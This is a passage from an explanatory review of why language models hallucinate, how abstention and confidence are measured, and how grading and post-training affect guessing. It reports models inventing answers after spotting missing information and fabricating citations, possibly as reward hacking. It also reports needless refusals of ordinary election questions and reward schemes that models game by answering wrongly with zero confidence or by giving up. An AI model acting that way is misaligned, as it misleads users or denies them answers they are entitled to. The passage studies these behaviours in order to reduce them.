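Watson gave the wrong type of answer when it named an artist instead of a period of art. Errors are harder to spot in answers that are partly right. When the British consumer organisation Which? asked about cancelled and delayed flights, Microsoft's Copilot replied that passengers are always entitled to a full refund, but they are entitled to one only in some cases. ChatGPT likewise said travel insurance was mandatory for visits to Schengen countries, although the law does not require it for visitors who travel without a visa. One wrong detail can easily be missed when a long answer has a single confidence figure. Splitting the answer into separate claims and testing each, as Farquhar and colleagues did with biographies, gives a better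 chance of finding the error.

### The same questions every day for ten weeks

Facts also go out of date. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, describes a test that put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. The charity's staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, on subjects ranging from simple facts to disputed matters such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers on accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance.

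The models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, though the rules differ between the four nations. A few answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

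Asking the same question repeatedly shows which answers change, but it would miss an outdated figure that a model gave every day. A changed answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may have been guessing, its developer may have updated it overnight, or a web search may have found a better page. Twenty-two questions are enough to show that these errors happen, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

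### Questions that need a different kind of reply

A system that applies one nation's rules to the whole United Kingdom has partly failed to notice that the question is incomplete. A better reply would give the rule for each nation or ask where the user lives. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a model handling an incomplete question well. Given the question "when is the last time we missed the ncaa tournament?", about American college sport, Qwen2.5 32B asked which team the user meant.

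Some questions rest on a false premise, such as "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?", one of Kirichenko and colleagues' examples. The right reply is that leopards don't have wings. Any answer that compares their speeds is wrong because it assumes they do.

Some questions leave out information needed to answer them. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a question about the price of a 36-minute payphone call. The question says that the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the 16th minute, but not what the rate is before that. Reasoning models in the Qwen3 family routinely note that the first rate is missing, then assume one and give an exact price.

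Declining a question that the system could have answered is also an error. Before the British election of July 2024, Google's Gemini often declined questions about it, while ChatGPT-4o generally answered them, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. Gemini probably declined more because of company policy than because of doubt about the facts. Misplaced doubt can also lead a system to decline. In Zong and colleagues' test, GPT-5 mini declined questions it would have got right. Fine-tuning models to abstain can increase incorrect refusals, as it did in two studies that Wen and colleagues cite.

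The table matches each error with the signals from the previous section and some outside checks. Some entries come from published tests, and others are inferences from how the signal works.

| Error | Likely to catch it | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up detail about a rare fact | Semantic entropy, if the detail changes between samples | Average token probability, because most of the words are ordinary |
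| Common misconception | A check against a reliable source | Agreement among samples |
| Mixed-up names | The probability of the name itself, or a probe trained on near misses | Average token probability of the whole sentence |
| Wrong type of answer | A separate check of the answer's type | Agreement, if every sample has the same wrong type |
| Partly right answer | A check of each claim | One confidence figure for the whole answer |
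| Outdated fact | A current, dated source | Agreement and token probability, if the training text supports the old fact |
| Accepting a false premise | A probe trained on such questions, some of the time | Token probability |
| One answer to an ambiguous question | Semantic entropy, if samples interpret the question differently | Semantic entropy, if they all interpret it the same way |
| Answer to an unanswerable question | A probe or, for some models, P(IK) | Token probability |
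| Needless abstention | Confidence in a guess that the system has to give anyway | Any signal that needs an answer to assess |

### Being unsure of an answer and noticing that there is none

Wen and colleagues write the answerability of a question *x* as *a*(*x*), which depends only on the question, and a model's confidence in an answer *y* as *c*(*x*, *y*), which depends on both the question and the answer. Token probabilities estimate how well the answer follows from the question as asked, so if the question contains a false assumption, an answer that accepts it may get a high probability.

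In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) measured how much the two differ. He tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, using up to 150 of each per model. He then compared three groups: answerable questions the model got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions.

For Gemma 2 2B, average confidence on a standardised scale was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. The model was about as confident when a question had no answer as when it got an ordinary question wrong. But a probe reading the model's hidden state just before it answered gave average answerability scores of 0.90 for questions the model got right, 0.86 for those it got wrong and −0.90 for unanswerable ones.

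Wagner trained simple classifiers of the same type on both sources, so that the comparison would be fair. These are the areas under the ROC curve across the five models:

| Source | Right answers against wrong ones | Answerable questions against unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Hidden state before the answer | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

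A strict enough threshold on answer confidence would still block most answers to unanswerable questions, but it would also block many right answers. Wagner allowed a policy to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most half of those the model would get wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, a threshold on answer confidence alone kept 5 of the 16 right answers in the final test. Separate thresholds for confidence and answerability kept 12, and a single score combining both kept 13. With only 16 right answers, the exact numbers mean little, but the advantage of using both signals is large.

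However, the near-perfect probe scores on SelfAware are misleading because its unanswerable questions use different words from the answerable ones. A classifier given only the words of the question scored 0.87. Wagner therefore turned to CREPE, a collection of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. He used 500 questions with a false premise and 500 without.

| Signal on CREPE | Area under the ROC curve, five models |
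|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.54–0.58 |
| P(IK), by asking the model | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words of the question alone | 0.59 |
| Trained probe on the hidden state | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference between average hidden states | 0.74–0.78 |

The hidden-state methods still did best, but by a much smaller margin. Wagner did not test semantic entropy, which might catch a false premise if the model explained it differently each time. The models tested are also small, and larger ones may judge premises better when asked.

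### Telling a model to check the premise

Telling a model to point out any false assumption instead of answering can make it challenge sound assumptions too. Wagner tested this instruction with Llama 3.1 8B on 120 CREPE questions with a false premise and 120 without. Under an ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly challenged a premise. With the added instruction, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. In one reply, it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. Qwen2.5 7B challenged sound premises slightly more often than false ones.

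Adding the instruction only for the 35% of questions that a probe scored as most suspicious made Llama more selective, so that it challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. Wagner's test had equal numbers of each, but only about a quarter of CREPE's questions rest on a false premise. At that rate, half of Llama's challenges would be justified with the probe, compared with 30% without it. A justified challenge can still contain a wrong correction. When Llama had the instruction for every question, an automatic check confirmed a correct challenge for only 47% of the false premises, though the check may have missed correct challenges that were worded differently.

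### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on a much wider range of questions with AbstentionBench. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain, as well as ordinary ones. Some questions have no known answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others have a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern facts that may have changed since training, lack necessary information or are unclear about what the user wants.

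A model counted as abstaining if it said it did not know, asked for clarification, corrected the premise or expressed enough uncertainty. Llama 3.1 8B classified the replies and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. The tested models rarely abstained when they should have answered, so Kirichenko and colleagues focused on how often they abstained when they should.

Model size made almost no difference to how often models abstained when they should have. Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of the questions that called for it with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. Training in step-by-step reasoning made models abstain much less often on such questions. The table compares two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were trained from.

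| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstained when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, made from Qwen2.5 32B | 80% | 43% |

Abstention fell by 20 points in one pair of models and 28 in the other. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

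The method may have exaggerated the drop. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and inserted the words "Final Answer" before the model replied, which encourages it to answer. They could not do this with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which abstained 66% of the time, as often as Llama 3.3. Changing o1's reasoning effort had no consistent effect.

Tülu 3 is a family of open models with a version released after each stage of training, so the effect of a single stage can be measured more directly. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers lowered average abstention by only 1 or 2 points, so the large drops in the table may not occur with every kind of reasoning training.

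### Does this still hold?

In September 2026, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues repeated the comparison with six pairs of open models in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They let the models write freely for up to 10,000 tokens and warned them that information might be missing. The gap between answering well and abstaining well was still larger in the reasoning models. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, but this result came from four of the six pairs. The gap is an imperfect measure of harm because it also widens when reasoning training improves the answers.

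On questions that called for abstention, the reasoning models usually identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning. They then kept going, and tended to write more than they did for answerable questions. Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave 24 questions, half of them answerable, to people recruited online. The 83 people who passed an attention check spent about as long on the unanswerable questions as on the answerable ones, and were better than the reasoning models at recognising when to abstain.

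Li and Gu's experiments in November 2026 suggest that identifying missing information and abstaining because of it are separate abilities. Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model, got 91% of answerable questions right but abstained on only 47% of unanswerable ones. Even when its reasoning identified a missing premise, it made up an answer more than 40% of the time. A two-sentence prompt to answer if the information was sufficient and otherwise abstain raised abstention to 75%.

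They then used only the payphone question to train the model to behave without the prompt as it did with it. After ten updates, it abstained on 86% of unanswerable questions, including ones about history and graduate-level science. It also declined 3.2% of answerable questions, up from none, and its accuracy on them fell to 87%. Training on the payphone question with the missing rate restored did not help, and two other incomplete questions helped very little. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) had already reported that reasoning models' internal states reflect that a problem is unsolvable, but their answers do not.

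There is less evidence on the larger commercial models. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), higher reasoning effort made OpenAI's GPT-5.4 less likely to abstain, but the test used images and instructions for robots, not factual questions. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports results from BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsense questions. Extended reasoning made most model families worse at recognising nonsense, but not Anthropic's.

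The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that until the second half of 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense prompts at least half the time. Anthropic's Claude models then began to challenge more than 70% of them. Arena concludes that developers can probably train this ability, and that it does not simply come with larger models or more reasoning.

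## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained. Kalai and colleagues give two reasons for such guesses in their *Nature* paper of April 2026, a first version of which appeared in September 2025. Pre-training makes some errors unavoidable, and developers then judge their models by accuracy, which rewards guessing.

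### Errors that come from pre-training

Kalai and colleagues show that a pre-trained model will make errors even if its training text contains no false statements. They compare writing valid text with labelling a given text as valid or invalid. Any model that can write can also label, because it gives every text a probability, and a text can be labelled valid if its probability is above a cut-off. If the labels are often wrong, the writing must often be wrong too.

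Half of the texts in the labelling test are valid and come from the same source as the training text. The other half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible ones. If there are |*V*| possible valid texts and |*E*| possible errors, and the cut-off is 1/|*E*|, then

$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate in labelling} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up only half of the test, so each one accounts for 1/(2|*E*|) of it. The model labels an error as valid only if it writes that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice that share. The model can also label a valid text as invalid by giving it too little probability. The missing probability then goes mostly to errors, because they far outnumber valid texts.

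The two subtracted terms are usually small. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, *δ*, is a simple measure of miscalibration that compares how much of the training text lies above the cut-off with how much of the model's output does. Pre-training tends to shrink *δ*, because whenever *δ* is above zero, scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down would improve the model's predictions.

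For example, suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364 and each date's probability is just below it. The model therefore labels every date invalid, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so the labelling error rate is 50%. With *δ* at zero, the formula gives a writing error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

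Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model lacks the fact it needs using a method from Alan Turing, which estimates the chance that the next item will be new from the share of items seen exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors mostly concern people whose birthdays never appeared in the data. The birthdays that appeared once only help to estimate how common such gaps are.

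With *N* training examples, of which a share *s* are facts that appear once, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With *s* at 20% and *δ* at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million, so the estimate of 20% is good only for large amounts of data. It is also close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every birthday in the data and guesses the others at random, and its error rate is close to *s*.

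Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. A model trained on that text reproduces how often "I don't know" follows each question, whether or not it has memorised the answer.

### What the proof assumes

The result about facts that appear only once in training assumes that each fact is random and unrelated to the others, with one correct answer and one way of writing it. It also assumes that the questions in training resemble the ones the model will face. Kalai and colleagues accept that this second assumption is unrealistic and expect more errors when the questions differ. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, proved a similar limit, but its analysis did not include questions or abstention.

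The formula gives no useful minimum error rate for facts that the data repeats many times, such as the capitals of countries, and models rarely get those wrong. It also does not explain why models invent references to publications, since most real publications appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

These limits apply to the pre-trained model, but not necessarily to a finished assistant. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its output would look nothing like the training text, so *δ* would be large and the formula would guarantee nothing. Calibration here means that the model's output matches the training text, so an assistant can lose it and still attach accurate confidence figures to its answers.

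### Why accuracy scores favour guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to do this, because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under this scoring, answering with any confidence above zero gives a higher expected score than abstaining. A random guess at a birthday, for example, scores 1/365 of a point on average.

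"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) examines ten tests used by popular leaderboards and finds only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer containing factual errors might score 5 or 6.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show that models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's models. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

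| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on answered questions | Average score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −0.04 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −0.51 |

By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

The *Nature* paper repeats the comparison. The newer model got 16.0% of questions right and abstained on 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right. When the prompt stated that mistakes carried no penalty and told the models to guess, the newer model abstained on only 1.5% and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. If its original answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the newer model's added answers were right, compared with 43% of the original ones. It had therefore mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong, and this lowered its accuracy score.

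### A check that reduces errors but lowers accuracy

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether scoring by accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting a method that reduces errors. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the SimpleQA questions. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they agreed, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

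Each cell in the table gives the result without the check, then with it. The wrong-answer figures follow from the published scores.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Wrong answers, no rule stated | Accuracy when told to guess | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
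| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the prompt did not state the scoring rule, the check reduced wrong answers for all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the rule, the check improved every model's score, with or without a penalty, which removed the conflict between reducing errors and scoring well.

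The result without a penalty is less impressive than it looks, because the check worked differently there. The models were told never to abstain, so the check picked the better of the two answers instead of withholding both. At a penalty of 1, the models also scored better with the check than without it when the prompt did not mention the penalty. Stating the penalty helped separately, by letting the models adjust. Without the check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 at a penalty of 1 when the prompt left out the penalty and 0.18 when the prompt included it.

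The models abstained more as the stated penalty for mistakes rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

This experiment shows which methods a scoreboard would encourage developers to adopt. No models were trained in it, so it cannot show that scoring by accuracy causes models to guess.

### How post-training changes confidence

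There is direct evidence that post-training changes how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says post-training improved the model's factual accuracy, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it as evidence that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on open questions. It measured a model's confidence as the share of 50 sampled answers that had the most common meaning. In more than 650 tests on trivia, obscure facts and mathematics, nearly all base models, including small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many post-trained models were overconfident.

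Their explanation resembles the argument about *δ*. Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to each of its top answers, but only 60% of them are right. Lowering that probability would improve its predictions of the training text, so pre-training tends to close the gap. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict example answers, has the same kind of objective. Training that maximises a reward has a different kind, as does direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable. In one family of models based on Mistral 7B, the base model and the supervised version were better calibrated than the version that was also trained with DPO.

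Step-by-step reasoning can worsen a model's calibration even without post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned before answering. The models' answers varied between attempts, but the most common answer was usually right.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. It counted the errors that matter most for abstention, those a model makes with near certainty, defined as an average token probability of at least 95%.

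| Model | Near-certain errors, base → post-trained | Calibration error, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 percentage points, but that is too little to account for the rise in calibration error. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to the questions that models had answered wrongly with near certainty, the post-trained models repeated 68% of their errors unchanged. Measures based on agreement between answers would miss these repeated errors.

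Part of the increase comes from the chat format. In a separate comparison, Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models. Near-certain errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. They attribute most of the effect to the changed weights, but by their own counts, removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral 7B, two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* also reports that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own rather than the user's.

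The type of post-training also affects how well a model's confidence indicates whether its answer is right. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen3 model on the same data using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO. Supervised fine-tuning gave a calibration error of 0.034 and an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, compared with 0.809 for reinforcement learning and 0.785 for DPO. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning appears to have undone some of the damage from that earlier training.

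Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found that the best post-training method depends on when the system uses the confidence score. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already received some post-training, and tested three kinds of further training on mathematics problems. One was on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides the tokens the smaller one writes. Their confidence score measures how strongly the model favours a few possible next tokens. Because this score isn't a probability, the results concern discrimination more than calibration.

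| Further training | Area under the ROC curve before reasoning | Accuracy, majority vote of all attempts | Accuracy, vote of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The second column measures how well the model's confidence at the start predicted whether the majority vote would solve the problem. After reinforcement learning, it predicted this worse than chance, because the model was usually more confident on problems it went on to fail. But this was also the only model whose confidence over a complete attempt clearly helped to pick out good answers. The distilled model's early confidence was useful, but later in the reasoning it became more confident in wrong attempts than in right ones. The supervised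 fine-tuned model's confidence during the reasoning was the best signal for stopping bad attempts early.

A system that declines questions before it starts reasoning would therefore do badly with this reinforcement-learning model. The study tested one 7-billion-parameter model, and only on mathematics, so results may differ for factual questions.

### How much does grading explain?

A practical objection to stating the scoring rule is that users seldom say how much a mistake would harm them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use, but reply that testing at several penalties shows whether a model can adjust its caution at all. A developer could also state a penalty in the instructions that accompany every question, although Moon's results suggest that it would have little effect on small open models.

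Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, accepts the argument about grading but thinks a penalty for wrong answers is too crude. Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 40%. One puts 59% on wrong answers and 1% on "I don't know", while the other puts 21% on wrong answers and 39% on "I don't know". A test that looks only at their top answers scores them the same. Burns's alternative is

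$$\text{score} = (p_{\text{right}} - p_{\text{wrong}}) \times (1 - p_{\text{abstain}})$$

which gives the first model −0.19 and the second 0.12. But this score can reward exaggeration. If a model has a 60% chance of being right on a question with two options, reporting 60% and 40% earns 0.04 on average, while reporting 100% and 0% earns 0.20. It would encourage a model to abstain when it has little idea of the answer, but it would not make its confidence more accurate.

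In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the focus on incentives. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can only continue text plausibly and cannot detect that it lacks a fact. In their view, better scoring might change how often it guesses, but only an outside check could prevent false answers. They cite their own system, which checks each answer against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail.

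No reward can supply a missing fact, but a model can still write "I don't know", and gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions. Kumaran and colleagues' experiments also showed that changing a model's internal activity changes how often it abstains. The success of an outside check does not show that other methods cannot work.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, put more weight on poor discrimination. They argue that models have become more accurate mainly by storing more facts, with less progress in separating what they know from what they don't. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model gets 25% of questions wrong and has an area under the ROC curve of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an area of 0.85, which is about the best that published methods achieve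 on realistic factual questions, it still has to withhold about 28% of them.

This objection is compatible with the argument about grading. If the 5% refers to all questions, the simulated model would go from 75 right and 25 wrong per 100 questions to 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 declined. Its accuracy score would fall by more than half because it discriminates poorly between its right and wrong answers. Whether the reduction in errors justifies that loss depends on the scoring rule. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, answering everything would still score higher, by 50 points to 31. With a penalty of 3, the cautious version would score higher, by 21 points to 0.

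Few studies have directly tested the claim that rewards during training teach models to make things up. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested a version of it, with predictions fixed in advance, using 900 questions on law, science and medicine and 12 open models at different stages of training. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in base models.

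Both results fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well supported. A scoring program that judged only the surface features of citations preferred the post-trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase invention most where the temptation was greatest, but this did not happen, even with three more models included. Post-trained models may instead be better at following the instruction to provide citations, whether or not they have real ones to give. Naboulsi's verdict on whether reward is the cause is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

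## Can training teach a model to report its doubt?

Rewarding only right answers encourages guessing, so an obvious remedy is to change what training rewards. Researchers have fine-tuned models on examples of when to decline, and have rewarded them for giving accurate confidence figures or for abstaining. With any of these methods, a model may learn to express doubt in whatever way scores well, whether or not its answer is likely to be wrong.

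### Fine-tuning on what the model knows

*R-Tuning* (2023) describes an early method. Developers ask a model a set of training questions and compare its answers with the correct ones. They then fine-tune it on examples that express certainty about the questions it got right and uncertainty about the ones it got wrong. In the main version, every example also includes the correct answer. A variant called R-Tuning-R instead trains the model to refuse with phrases such as "I do not know".

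Models with 3 to 13 billion parameters trained with R-Tuning-R refused most questions in test sets made up entirely of unanswerable questions, while models with ordinary fine-tuning seldom did. This is weak evidence that the trained models can judge which questions to refuse, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on such a set. The wording of a question can also reveal that it is unanswerable, as Wagner found with SelfAware.

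Getting a model to say "I don't know" is easy. Zong and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to give that reply if it was uncertain, without training it to do so, and it declined to answer 99.8% of the PopQA questions.

The training examples reflect what one model knew when they were made. If developers reuse them for a different model, they may teach it to sound certain about facts it never learned. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring the model's current answers.

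### Rewarding accurate confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model answers each question several times, a program scores the responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

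$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\bigl[1 - (1 - q)^2\bigr] - (1 - p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p*, so the model gets the highest expected reward, *p*², by stating its true chance of being right. Because *p*² rises with *p*, choosing the most likely answer also increases the expected reward. Suppose one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has 30%. With accurate confidence, their expected rewards are 0.49 and 0.09. Claiming 100% confidence in the better answer would lower its expected reward to 0.40.

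Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training, covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Area under ROC curve | Six other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | Area under ROC curve |
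|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The last column is the best evidence that the model learned more than to state lower confidence. That alone could improve its calibration, but it would not make the model better at separating right answers from wrong ones on new subjects. Still, a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is large.

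Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the model rewarded only for right answers to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The confidence-trained model's error rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when the analysis was left out of its responses.

The stated confidence figures were not always consistent with each other. If a model gives several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidence in them should add up to no more than 100%. The totals stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets.

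Training on mathematics gave similar results. The calibration error on mathematics problems was 0.10, compared with 0.26 when the reward was based only on right answers. Damani and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model beforehand on 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This lowered the calibration error on unfamiliar datasets from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy there fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

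*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trains the model with an entropy-derived uncertainty score as the target, instead of a right-or-wrong mark. If that entropy measures disagreement among sampled answers, the method could miss mistakes that the model makes every time.

### Rewards that encourage wrong answers

Rewarding calibration alone would be a mistake, because a model could earn the highest possible score, 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. An answer with a 70% chance of being right would earn −0.21 on average, even if the model accurately reported 70% confidence.

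Adding a reward for right answers fixes this only if the reward is large enough. If the squared gap counts double, the expected reward with accurate confidence is 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative when *p* is below 50%. On those questions, the model does better by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence, which scores zero. Tan and colleagues prove that the squared gap must count no more than correctness. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) likewise concludes that correctness needs the greater weight.

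Tan and colleagues compared rewards on three small models, using two mathematics datasets and two versions of HotpotQA. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 3B on the HotpotQA version with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.9% | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Right answers only | 42.0% | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Right answers, minus the squared gap | 41.7% | 0.06 | 0.75 |
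| Right answers, minus twice the squared gap | 28.6% | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Right answers, plus a logarithmic confidence score | 9.5% | 0.02 | 0.97 |

The model in the last row has the best calibration and the best discrimination, but it is nearly useless because it learned to give up on most questions. Giving up, for example by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, made its confidence easy to get right. A reported improvement in calibration from training therefore means little without the model's accuracy.

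The model gave up more often on harder questions. Doubling the squared gap cut accuracy from 63% to 53% when both relevant paragraphs were present, and from 20% to 10% when both were missing. Giving up may be the right response when the evidence is missing, but accuracy also fell when the model had both paragraphs it needed.

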